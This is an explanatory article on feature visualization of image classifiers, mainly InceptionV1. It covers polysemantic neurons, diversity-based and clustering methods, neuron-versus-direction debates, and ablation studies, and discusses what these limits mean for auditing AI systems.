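# Polysemantic neurons and misleading feature visualizations: limits reported from 2017 to 2019 and what they meant for AI safety

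## What feature visualization is and what it was hoped to do for safety

Feature visualization is a method for studying artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind most modern image recognition. A researcher chooses one part of a network and uses a computer to generate an image that makes that part respond strongly. The image is evidence of what the part detects, such as an edge at some angle, a patch of fur or the front of a car. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI used the method to chart the inside of one image classifier in detail. They hoped this kind of work would help people check whether AI systems are safe, and they also reported the method's limits.

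### The network under study

Most of the work concerns a single network, which *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced as GoogLeNet and later authors mostly call InceptionV1. It won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "snorkel", "frying pan" and "carbonara". The network takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a probability for each class. Training adjusted millions of numerical weights until the answers came out right. Because engineers did not write the classification rules themselves, knowing how the network was built does not explain what its parts do.

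The computation passes through layers of neurons between input and output. Each neuron takes numbers from a patch of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The final number is the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds, with zero meaning no response.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same detectors at every position in the image. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture a layer's activations as a cube. Two dimensions of the cube are the position in the image, and the third is the detector. A neuron is one cell of the cube (one detector at one position), and a channel is a slice (one detector at all positions). Researchers refer to a channel by its layer and unit number, as in "mixed4e, unit 55". All the neurons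 in a channel share their weights, so a finding about one usually applies to the rest, and researchers often write "neuron" when they mean the channel.

The layer names follow the network's structure. The network starts with a few ordinary convolutional layers (conv2d0 to conv2d2), followed by nine larger blocks (mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, then mixed5a and mixed5b). Each block runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs. In the design of Szegedy and colleagues, the grid of positions shrinks from 28 by 28 in mixed3a to 7 by 7 in mixed5b, while the number of channels grows from 256 to 1,024. The nine blocks have 5,488 channels in total but far more neurons. mixed4a alone has 512 channels at 196 positions, or 100,352 neurons. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over the grid, and a last layer turns the 1,024 averages into one score per class,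 called a logit. The network computes the class probabilities from these logits.

Pictures from successive layers show increasingly complex content. The opening caption of the main 2017 article, reproduced in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (Koop, 2021), labels the pictures from conv2d0 as edges, mixed3a as textures, mixed4a as patterns, mixed4b and mixed4c as parts, and mixed4d and mixed4e as objects. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019), a post on Google's research blog, compares the pictures that count towards the class "cabbage" at three depths. In mixed3b they are unspecific. In mixed4c they look like leaves that could belong to any plant, and in mixed5b the leaves curl into balls.

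### Making an image by optimization

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) named the basic procedure "activation maximization".

1. The researcher chooses a neuron or channel and holds the trained weights fixed.
2. The computer generates an image of random noise.
3. It runs the image through the network and reads off the chosen activation.
4. It works backwards through the layers to find the gradient. An image of this size consists of 150,528 numbers (three colour values for each pixel), and the gradient states, for each of them, how much the activation would change if that number rose slightly.
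5. It shifts every number a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
6. It returns to step 3 with the altered image.

Activation maximization uses the same kind of gradient as training, but it changes the image instead of the weights. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran this process for 2,560 steps to produce most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write the aim of the search as a formula:

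x∗ = argmaxₓ ( aᵢ(x) − R(x) )

Here x is any candidate image, treated as a list of numbers, and aᵢ(x) is the activation it produces in the chosen neuron i. The penalty R(x) grows when the image has properties the researcher wants to keep out. "Argmax" picks out the image for which the activation minus the penalty is largest, and x∗ is that image. A researcher can visualize a channel by replacing aᵢ(x) with the whole channel's activations, or an output class by replacing it with the class's logit.

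The penalty is there because the search otherwise ends in noise. Left to itself, the procedure finds fine-grained, meaningless patterns that drive the neuron hard and look like nothing in a photograph. Researchers call any measure against this regularization. It need not take the form of a subtracted penalty. In practice Yosinski and colleagues cleaned up the image a little after each step instead, for example by blurring it:

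x ← r( x + η · ∂aᵢ/∂x )

In this update ∂aᵢ/∂x is the gradient from step 4, η is the size of the step and r is the cleaning operation.

In the 2009 version, Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall magnitude of the image instead of adding a penalty, since otherwise a search could raise many activations just by making the pixel values larger. This version has an exact solution for a neuron in the first layer. Before any cut-off at zero, the neuron's activation is a weighted sum of pixel values, and among all images of a given magnitude the sum is largest when the image is proportional to the weights. The picture of a first-layer neuron is therefore a picture of its weights. Deeper layers have no such exact solution, so the search stops when no small change to the image increases the activation, and a quite different image might still produce a stronger response.

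Erhan and colleagues tested whether different starting points lead to the same picture. They tried nine random starts for each neuron in small networks trained on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. Most starts ended in roughly the same pattern, a result they called surprising. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, different starts no longer led to the same image. They suggested that expecting a simple picture of a higher-layer neuron was perhaps unrealistic as images grew, although they thought convolutional networks might do better. An input to InceptionV1 has about 125 times as many pixels as those larger patches.

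### Why not simply look at photographs?

An easier way to study a neuron is to search a dataset for the real images that make it respond most strongly, which researchers call dataset examples. But different features often appear together in photographs. If a neuron's strongest examples all show dogs on lawns, a researcher can't tell from the photographs alone whether it responds to fur, ears or grass.

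Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred optimization because it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. The search starts from noise and changes the image to raise the activation, so grass should appear only if grass itself raises it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) later described this as establishing a causal link. Optimization is also more flexible, because a researcher can optimize an image to activate two neurons at once, even if no photograph in the dataset does.

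In a near copy of AlexNet, an older classifier, Yosinski and colleagues found a channel whose nine strongest training images did not show everything it responded to. Those images suggested that the channel detected dog faces, and none contained a flower. But it also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of a webcam, and the optimized images partly showed that response.

Dataset examples still have some advantages. They vary naturally and include images that excite a neuron only moderately, whereas a plain optimization run returns a single extreme case. Feature visualization shows that certain content causes a neuron to activate more strongly, but not that this content accounts for most of the neuron's activity on ordinary photographs. *Zoom In* uses dataset examples to show what accounts for that activity, and it treats the two kinds of evidence as much stronger together than apart.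 In a companion article, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues compared a feature visualization to a variable name in a computer program, a meaningful label that replaces an arbitrary number but isn't meant to capture everything the neuron does.

### From 2009 to the activation atlas

After the 2009 report, the next step to reach a wide public came from Google in June 2015. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) turned noise into recognizable images of bananas. They found that this worked only if they required the image to share some statistics with natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a whole layer responded to, which made birds appear in clouds. Two weeks later they released the code, and the technique became known as DeepDream.

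One of their results was an early example of using visualization to find a fault in a network. When they optimized images for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and suggested that visualization could help people correct such training mishaps.

*Feature Visualization*, published in the online journal Distill on 7 November 2017, shifted the focus from whole layers to individual channels and presented a picture of every channel in GoogLeNet. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the Google blog post that accompanied the next article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) acknowledged that the pictures still did not show how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

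The next article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published on 6 March 2018, combined feature visualization with attribution, a family of methods for estimating how much each part of an input or a layer contributed to an output. Given a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a user could see that a channel whose visualization resembled a floppy ear had responded, along with an estimate of how much that response raised the score for "Labrador retriever".

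Carter, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the activation atlas a year later, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (6 March 2019). They reasoned that neurons rarely work in isolation, so they visualized common combinations of them. They ran one million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded, for each photograph, the activations of all the channels in a layer at one random position. They then laid these activations out on a plane with similar ones close together, divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and made a picture of each average.

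"Activation Atlas" reports that the part of the atlas supporting "great white shark" contained something like a baseball. When the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". They attributed this to a single detector that responded to both the ball's red stitching and the shark's teeth and pink mouth. They tested ten hand-designed patches of this sort on 1,000 images each, and the patches switched the label to the intended class about two times in five. The paper notes that other methods of fooling classifiers are far more reliable, but these patches were of interest because people had designed them from an understanding of the model.

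Researchers still use both feature visualization and InceptionV1, the 2014 classifier. *VITAL* (2025) presents a newer form of feature visualization and applies it to later architectures, including vision transformers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders, a more recent tool for separating mixed activations into features, to the older network.

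### The hope for safety, and three limits

At the end of their 2018 article, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wrote that if researchers could build powerful and trustworthy interfaces of this kind, interpretability promised to be a strong tool for "enabling meaningful human oversight" and for building AI systems that are fair, safe and aligned, meaning that they act as people intend. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* said that engineers can review the code of ordinary critical software path by path, but that the lack of a comparable understanding of neural networks makes them harder to audit.

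An auditor who relies on pictures needs them to show correctly what the network computes on the inputs that matter. The researchers who made the pictures found three reasons to doubt that they do. First, some neurons respond to several things with no evident common property. Unit 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Second, the picture depends on the regularization a researcher chooses, because weak constraints let in noise and strong ones can add content that does not come from the neuron. Third, even a genuine picture can mislead, because it may show only one of the several kinds of input that make the neuron respond.

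## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things with no evident common property. A broad neuron also responds to inputs that look different from one another, but a person can name something they share. If a neuron for balls fires, an observer can infer that the image probably contains some kind of ball, but if a neuron for cats and cars fires, the observer has to check other neurons to find out which is there. Researchers call each kind of input that excites a neuron a facet, and both broad and polysemantic neurons have several.

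### From balls to cats and cars

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once for the same neuron, with a reward for making them differ, to show the neuron's different facets. They placed these images next to dataset examples and an image made without the reward.

Unit 9 of mixed5a is broad. Its varied images show several types of ball that look quite different from one another.

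Unit 143 of mixed4a is harder to interpret. The varied images all contain the texture of fur, but some have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards. The plain image contains eyes and only downward-curving edges, so a viewer who saw it alone might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. The dataset examples also broadly fit the fur pattern, and they include a spoon whose texture and colour are close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. Someone who listed only the objects in those photographs ("dogs, a spoon") might think the unit responds to an odd mixture, although a fur-like texture accounts for all of them.

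The third case comes from a different network, a near copy of AlexNet. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) generated images for the output neuron of the class "grocery store". Its facets include rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier and the front of the shop seen from the car park. These share no obvious shape, colour or texture. They are connected by their label, because training rewarded the neuron for responding to every photograph in the class. The facets also overlap with other classes. For two of the generated images, the network's top predictions were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second.

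Neurons in the hidden layers, between input and output, have no label that explains why they respond to different things. The varied images for unit 55 of layer mixed4e show cats, foxes and cars. Cat and fox faces resemble each other, but car bodies seem unrelated to them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took examples like this as a sign that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

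### Finding facets by clustering photographs

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suspected that ordinary activation maximization mixes facets because nothing steers the search toward a single one, so different areas of the image may develop into fragments of different facets. To address this, they started the search from an image more specific than random noise.

1. They collected images that excite the neuron. For an output neuron, these were the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class. For a hidden neuron, they took the 1,000 images that excited it most out of a set of 50,000.
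2. They ran each image through the network and recorded the activations in one layer. In the layer they used for output neurons, this gives 4,096 numbers per image.
3. They compressed these numbers to 50 and then to two, so that each image became a point on a plane, with similar images close together.
4. They divided the points into ten clusters.
5. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre into one blurred picture.
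6. They ran activation maximization once from each blurred picture.

The blurred average supplies the colours and rough layout of one facet, and the search fills in the detail. For the class "bell pepper", the method produced separate images of a single red pepper, several red ones, yellow ones and green ones on the plant. In a further experiment, searches that began from a blend of two photographs from different clusters often settled on one facet or the other instead of a hybrid, which supports the idea that the starting point matters. The researcher still has to choose the number of clusters, and Nguyen and colleagues left open how to find the true number of facets.

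Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed first in rotation and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object.

The results were strangest in the two hidden layers just before the output. The visualization of one neuron there looked like a combination of a scuba diver and a turtle. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might describe it best. They offered two explanations and noted that both could be true. Their clusters may have mixed different kinds of image, in which case using more clusters might separate the turtles from the divers. Or the neuron may really respond to a mix of things, or represent an abstract concept, because the network uses it to classify many different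 types of image.

The paper's supplement makes the "underwater" reading less convincing. The same neuron also fired for bells, human faces and trucks. The search ended in something like a turtle with goggles whichever cluster's average it started from, including those of human faces and cars, so impure clusters can't easily explain the hybrid.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to find out what the neuron detects using two methods that trace its response back to the pixels responsible. Deconvolution produced pictures too noisy to interpret. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also those of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels. This raised the possibility that the neuron detects a circular outline vaguely like a pair of goggles, which most of the images contain. If so, it would be responding to one simple shape shared by different objects.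 Nguyen and colleagues concluded that it was unclear what the neuron detects.

### The diversity term

In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized a small set of images together. To the usual aim of raising the activation, they added a "diversity term" that rewards the images for differing from one another. Mordvintsev had introduced this term earlier, and Olah refined it. The method needs no photographs or clusters.

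The term first summarizes each image by a table called a Gram matrix, which has one row and one column for every channel in a layer n:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ layerₙ[x, y, i] · layerₙ[x, y, j], summed over all positions (x, y)

The entry Gᵢⱼ is large when channels i and j respond strongly at the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table records which channels respond together but not where in the image. The search therefore gains little from drawing the same ball in another corner. Researchers had already used such tables in style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a given artwork.

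The diversity term then compares the tables of every two images s and t in the set:

C = − Σ ( vec(Gₛ) · vec(Gₜ) ) / ( ‖vec(Gₛ)‖ ‖vec(Gₜ)‖ ), summed over all s and t with s ≠ t

"Vec" turns a table into one long list of numbers. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists, a standard measure of similarity. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when no position is nonzero in both, and it can't be negative because activations in this network never are. With four images, the sum counts each of the six pairs twice, so C ranges from −12 when the images are identical to 0 when every pair has a cosine of 0. Raising C therefore makes the images less alike, while the ordinary objective ensures that each one still activates the neuron strongly.

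The method showed four facets of unit 97 in mixed4a, all curvy. It also corrected the first interpretation of the fur detector and revealed that unit 55 responds to cars.

The diversity term can add things unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes, and can make images differ in unnatural ways. A viewer might want the ball detector's images to clearly separate footballs from golf balls and tennis balls, but the term doesn't guarantee that. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought that methods based on real photographs could split facets more naturally, though such methods may reveal less about how a network behaves on different data. They also wrote that they did not yet understand the benefits of the term's different forms.

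Varied pictures alone are therefore weak evidence of polysemanticity, since the method rewards variety whether or not the neuron has several facets. Dataset examples provide a check, because the diversity term does not affect which photographs excite a neuron. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* bases its judgement that many GoogLeNet neurons have a clear meaning partly on this check, using photographs that excited the neurons to different degrees as well as diverse optimized images.

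### Where the word comes from

*Feature Visualization* describes neurons like unit 55 as representing "strange mixtures of ideas" but gives them no name. Four months later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* called them "poly-semantic", which later authors wrote without the hyphen, and gave the example of a neuron that mixes the ideas "cat" and "car".

The word appears in a passage about whether users can trust the article's interfaces, which attach one picture to each neuron. This makes sense only if the neuron means roughly the same thing across inputs. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suggested showing several diverse pictures for a neuron, or replacing single neurons with combinations that separate the mixed ideas. They also argued that people can find it useful to think of a feature as a detector even if it is imperfect.

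Researchers described polysemantic neurons before they called them that. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, credit the supplement of the 2016 paper and the 2017 article as perhaps the first to identify such neurons explicitly in convolutional image classifiers. They add an example from a later implementation of InceptionV1, a neuron that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe to boats. The channel for dog faces and flowers that Yosinski and colleagues described in 2015 would also fit the definition, though they had no special term for it.

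Nguyen and colleagues called their neurons "multifaceted", a wider term that also covers neurons responding to different forms of one thing. One of their examples was a neuron in the human brain that responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry in costume and to her printed name, which look nothing alike but concern the same person. According to Black and colleagues, neuroscientists use the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons that respond to mixtures.

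### What would show that two things are unrelated?

A neuron is called polysemantic when the things it responds to have no evident property in common, but what is evident depends on the observer. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, point out that a neuron for cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) classes a neuron that responds to donuts and carrots as polysemantic, but acknowledges that a higher-level concept can sometimes cover both members of such a pair. The concept "food" would cover both donuts and carrots.

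A network may also use properties that people have no word for. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) warned that a network might learn abstractions that seem alien to us. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, allows for this in its definitions. It describes the concepts that excite a polysemantic neuron as appearing unrelated "from a human perspective", and it does not require a concept to have a natural human description.

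Using another trained model to measure similarity can reduce the dependence on individual taste. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if the examples that activate it most strongly divide into subsets that point in diverging directions in a semantic space. This makes the judgement repeatable, but the result depends on how the second model measures similarity.

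A hidden common property sometimes comes to light when researchers test for it directly. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, did this for language models, whose neurons respond to pieces of text. A neuron that fires for sentences about lenders and sentences about riversides looks polysemantic, until one notices that both contain the word "bank". They chose 407 words with at least two distinct senses and compared activations across four kinds of sentence pair:

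| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In all nine models that Ait Hou and Hwa tested, pairs that shared only the word had more similar activations than pairs that shared only the meaning. They corrected a standard polysemanticity score for this effect in GPT-2, an older language model. The correction reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one middle layer, and an average of 10.4% across layers. They consider these figures a conservative lower bound. Most of the flagged neurons stayed flagged, but the experiment tested for only one overlooked property, and there could be others.

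A different kind of test looks at how each input reaches the neuron. *PURE* (2024) assumes that if a neuron detects two separate features, each will excite it through its own set of neurons in earlier layers. It divides one neuron in this way into a part for hairy dogs and a part for mazes. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, make a similar assumption and look one layer back. Because a neuron adds up weighted inputs, the contribution of each upstream neuron is easy to calculate:

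c = W ⊙ q

Here q lists the upstream activations, W lists the neuron's weights, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Bağcı and colleagues compute c for each of the inputs that excite the neuron most and cluster the results. If dogs, violins and oceans excite a neuron through different upstream neurons, the contributions should form three clusters. The method then replaces the neuron with one subunit per cluster and divides the original weights among them, so the subunits' activations always add up to the neuron's original activation and the network's output stays the same.

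They tried this on a late layer of DINOv2, an image model. One of their measures was how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across all the images, including weak activations. The average score rose from 10.5 for the original units to 34.1 for the subunits. They could therefore separate much of what looked mixed by using the network's own connections, without anyone labelling the images.

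Two things can excite a neuron through different upstream neurons and still be related. Footballs and tennis balls, for example, might excite a ball detector through different upstream neurons because their textures differ. Different upstream neurons do suggest that the network had not already combined the two things in the previous layer. It might be more revealing to find that cats and cars excited unit 55 through the same upstream neurons, since that would point to a shared property that people had missed.

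### How common are they?

The 2018 article reports "many" neurons in InceptionV1 without a clean meaning, including the polysemantic ones, but gives no count. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had chosen the network partly because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so the network may not be typical. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) described polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for later research on the network. It used sparse autoencoders to split some of these neurons in the early layers into features with a more consistent meaning.

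Recent studies have measured polysemanticity, but they don't all define it the same way. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is salient for more than one concept. The concepts are the classes of a dataset, and the salient neurons for a class are the 30% that respond most strongly to it. In GPT-2, the salient neurons for the two classes of IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, overlap by more than 60%. Two lists of that length drawn at random would already overlap by about 30%. The definition also doesn't require the concepts to be unrelated. A neuron that responds to actors' names could be salient for both kinds of review and still have a single meaning.

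*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) uses a stricter definition. Gupta and Kumar studied ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and collected the 50 image patches that most excite each channel. A channel scores high if its patches form well-separated clusters, the clusters match different class labels, and each cluster has one clearly best description in words. They score each criterion separately, rescale the scores against a random baseline, and multiply them, so a low value on any one lowers the overall score. Channels in the last block of layers scored higher than those in the block before it, and their median was above the earlier block's 75th percentile. Most high-scoring channels had two or three clusters. In one of them, about half the patches showed column-like structures and the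 rest showed foliage.

There are reasons to treat these scores with caution. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the new channel ranking had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the old one. When they changed the model that matches clusters to words, the correlation for that part of the score was about 0.21. The random baseline for clustering, as they describe it, is also doubtful because it rotates all the data points together, which preserves the distances between them and so can't break up any clusters.

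They also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the patch that activated each one most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it. They took this as confirmation that the clusters are real. But both clusters came from the channel's strongest responses, so a polysemantic channel should respond strongly to either, and the drop needs an explanation.

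Other work treats polysemanticity as a matter of degree. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), a person and a language model each label clusters of text that excite a neuron and rate how polysemantic the neuron is. Both rated one neuron in GPT-2 XL as polysemantic, but they disagreed about some of what it responds to. The person's labels included "separation" and "encryption", and the labeling model's included "recollection" and "personal experiences". *NeuronScope* (2026) finds polysemanticity in a newer language model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the text that excites one neuron falls into several well-separated groups.

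Dravid, Bahri and colleagues provide the broadest comparison across model sizes. They separated "Rosetta neurons" from all other neurons. A Rosetta neuron has a close counterpart in an independently trained model, meaning that each is the other's best match when both models process the same inputs. For image models in the OpenCLIP family, they tested 500 Rosetta neurons and 500 others at each model size. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where the neuron responded, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all.

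To check this procedure, Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict which of ten new images would excite a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also varied the number of images it saw when judging a neuron, from two to 50. The more images GPT-5.4 saw, the fewer neurons it judged to have a single meaning, though the share began to level off at around 20 images. Anyone who judges a neuron from a handful of photographs is therefore likely to underestimate how mixed it is.

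In larger models, a larger share of the Rosetta neurons had a single meaning, but a smaller share of the other neurons did. Rosetta neurons also made up a smaller share of all neurons. In both image and language models, their number grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons would have about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons. The image model DINOv3 was an exception, as its number of Rosetta neurons showed no steady trend with size. Dravid and colleagues suspect that extra constraints in its training changed how its neurons organize features.

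## Whether single neurons are the right thing to examine

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars may be easier to understand in combination with other neurons. Researchers look for useful combinations by treating a layer's activations as coordinates in a space where each neuron is an axis. They have disagreed about whether those axes are easier to interpret than other directions in the space.

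### Directions in activation space

A layer with two neurons, A and B, produces two activations for every input. These can be plotted as a point on a plane, with A's activation as the horizontal coordinate and B's as the vertical one. *Feature Visualization* calls the space of all such points activation space. Real layers have more dimensions. In mixed4a, for example, the activations at one image position form a point in 512 dimensions, one for each channel.

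A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons. Suppose A responds equally to cats and cars, while B responds only to cars. A cat produces the point (4, 0) and a car produces (4, 4). A alone can't tell them apart, but the direction (1, −1), which means "A minus B", can:

cat: 1 · 4 + (−1) · 0 = 4
car: 1 · 4 + (−1) · 4 = 0

The dot product, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, measures how strongly an input activates a direction. A direction that combines two neurons can detect cats even if neither neuron does so alone. Researchers can visualize a direction as easily as a neuron, by optimizing an image to increase the dot product instead of a single activation.

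Each neuron is also a direction, so neuron A is (1, 0) and neuron B is (0, 1). In one example from *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a neuron for "black and white" to a neuron for "mosaic", and the resulting picture showed a black-and-white mosaic.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new ones, each mixing A and B in equal amounts. This loses no information, because rotating them back recovers the original activations. So the geometry alone doesn't make the original axes more meaningful than the new ones. But the network does treat them differently, because it replaces negative totals with zero separately for each neuron. Experiments are needed to determine whether this leads training to place meaningful features along the original axes.

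### Neurons compared with random directions

*Feature Visualization* cites two earlier experiments that seem to conflict. In the first, from 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that the images with the highest values along a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those that most activated a single neuron. If that is right, finding a theme in the images that most activate a neuron doesn't show that the neuron is a natural unit of the network.

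In the second experiment, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored how well each channel matches concepts that people have labelled, rather than relying on a viewer's impression.

1. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They tested channels against 1,197 concepts.
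2. For each channel, they found the activation level that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time, over all positions in all the images.
3. They marked the regions of each image where the channel exceeded that level.
4. They compared those regions with the regions labelled for each concept.

The comparison uses a ratio called intersection over union:

IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them)

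The areas are totals over the dataset. A ratio of 1 means the channel responds strongly exactly where the concept appears. Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeded 0.04. That is a loose standard, but they found that other thresholds did not change how the networks ranked relative to each other.

In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, human raters judged 71% of the automatic labels to be good descriptions of what the channels responded to, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only the channels that people had already found interpretable.

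Bau and colleagues then rotated the axes of the last convolutional layer at random, so that each of its 256 channels became a mixture of all of them. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if meaningful directions were everywhere. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated layer was no less useful for classification, because the next layer could undo the rotation and produce the same outputs. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't explain why its neurons are interpretable. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concluded that channels are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of arbitrarily chosen axes.

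This is good evidence that the axes are special, but not that each neuron has a single meaning. One channel could pass the threshold for several concepts, and the analysis kept only the best match, so a channel for cats and cars could count as a car detector. Some of the examples do look broad or mixed. In a version of GoogLeNet trained on places, one channel responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. The score can also miss a meaningful channel if Broden doesn't include its concept.

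How closely neurons line up with concepts also depends on training. Bau and colleagues retrained their AlexNet with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations within the network. Accuracy was 50.5%, against about 50.0% without it, but interpretability fell significantly, so networks that perform equally well can differ in how easily their individual neurons can be interpreted. Bau and colleagues suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training.

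In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. They considered this broadly consistent with both earlier results. They hand-picked the random directions they pictured for interpretability, so the pictures can't show how often random directions are interpretable. Much of the conflict between the earlier results may come from how each measured interpretability. A viewer who can name any shared property will often find one in a handful of images, whereas Network Dissection accepts only concepts on a fixed list and requires the concept's position in the image to match that of the activation.

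Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and that they did not know whether particularly meaningful directions exist. They could show how a few directions interact by gradually blending one neuron's picture into another's, but hundreds of directions interact at once in a real network.

### Removing neurons one at a time

A neuron can have a clear meaning and still contribute little to the network's output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* by removing neurons. They set the activation of one neuron, or of a whole channel in a convolutional network, to zero for every input and measured how much worse the network performed.

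They first asked how networks that memorize their training data differ from networks that learn general patterns. To force memorization, they trained some networks on images with shuffled labels. As the researchers removed more neurons, these networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones. Similarly, among 200 networks trained on correct labels from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. Heavy reliance on single neurons seemed to be a sign of memorization.

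Morcos and colleagues then asked whether the neurons that respond mainly to one class matter most. They measured class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the neuron's highest average activation for any class, and μ_rest is its average activation across all the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 for snorkels and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. It would score 1 if it responded only to snorkels and 0 if it responded equally to every class.

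Selective neurons mattered no more than others. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

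Morcos and colleagues warned that methods that study highly selective neurons, or search for a neuron's optimal input, may be misleading. They gave as an example activation maximization, the method behind feature visualization. But they noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A curve detector that helps to recognize hundreds of classes would score near zero on their index, yet a picture of a curve could describe it well. Their results are evidence against judging a neuron's importance by its preference for one class, but much weaker evidence on whether neurons for curves or fur are worth examining.

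### Does the average hide the damage?

A network's overall accuracy can barely change even when its accuracy on one class falls sharply. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the removals and measured each class separately. When they removed a channel for beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall channel cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50%.

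For more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing just that one channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. The more class-selective a channel was, the more its removal tended to lower accuracy on the worst-affected class.

Picking the worst effect among 365 classes could exaggerate small chance differences, so the result needs a comparison. Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer at random and removed directions along the new axes. The worst single-class drops were smaller for these directions than for the original channels. This supports the Network Dissection result with a different kind of evidence, which measures the effect on the network's answers and doesn't depend on whether a channel matches a human concept.

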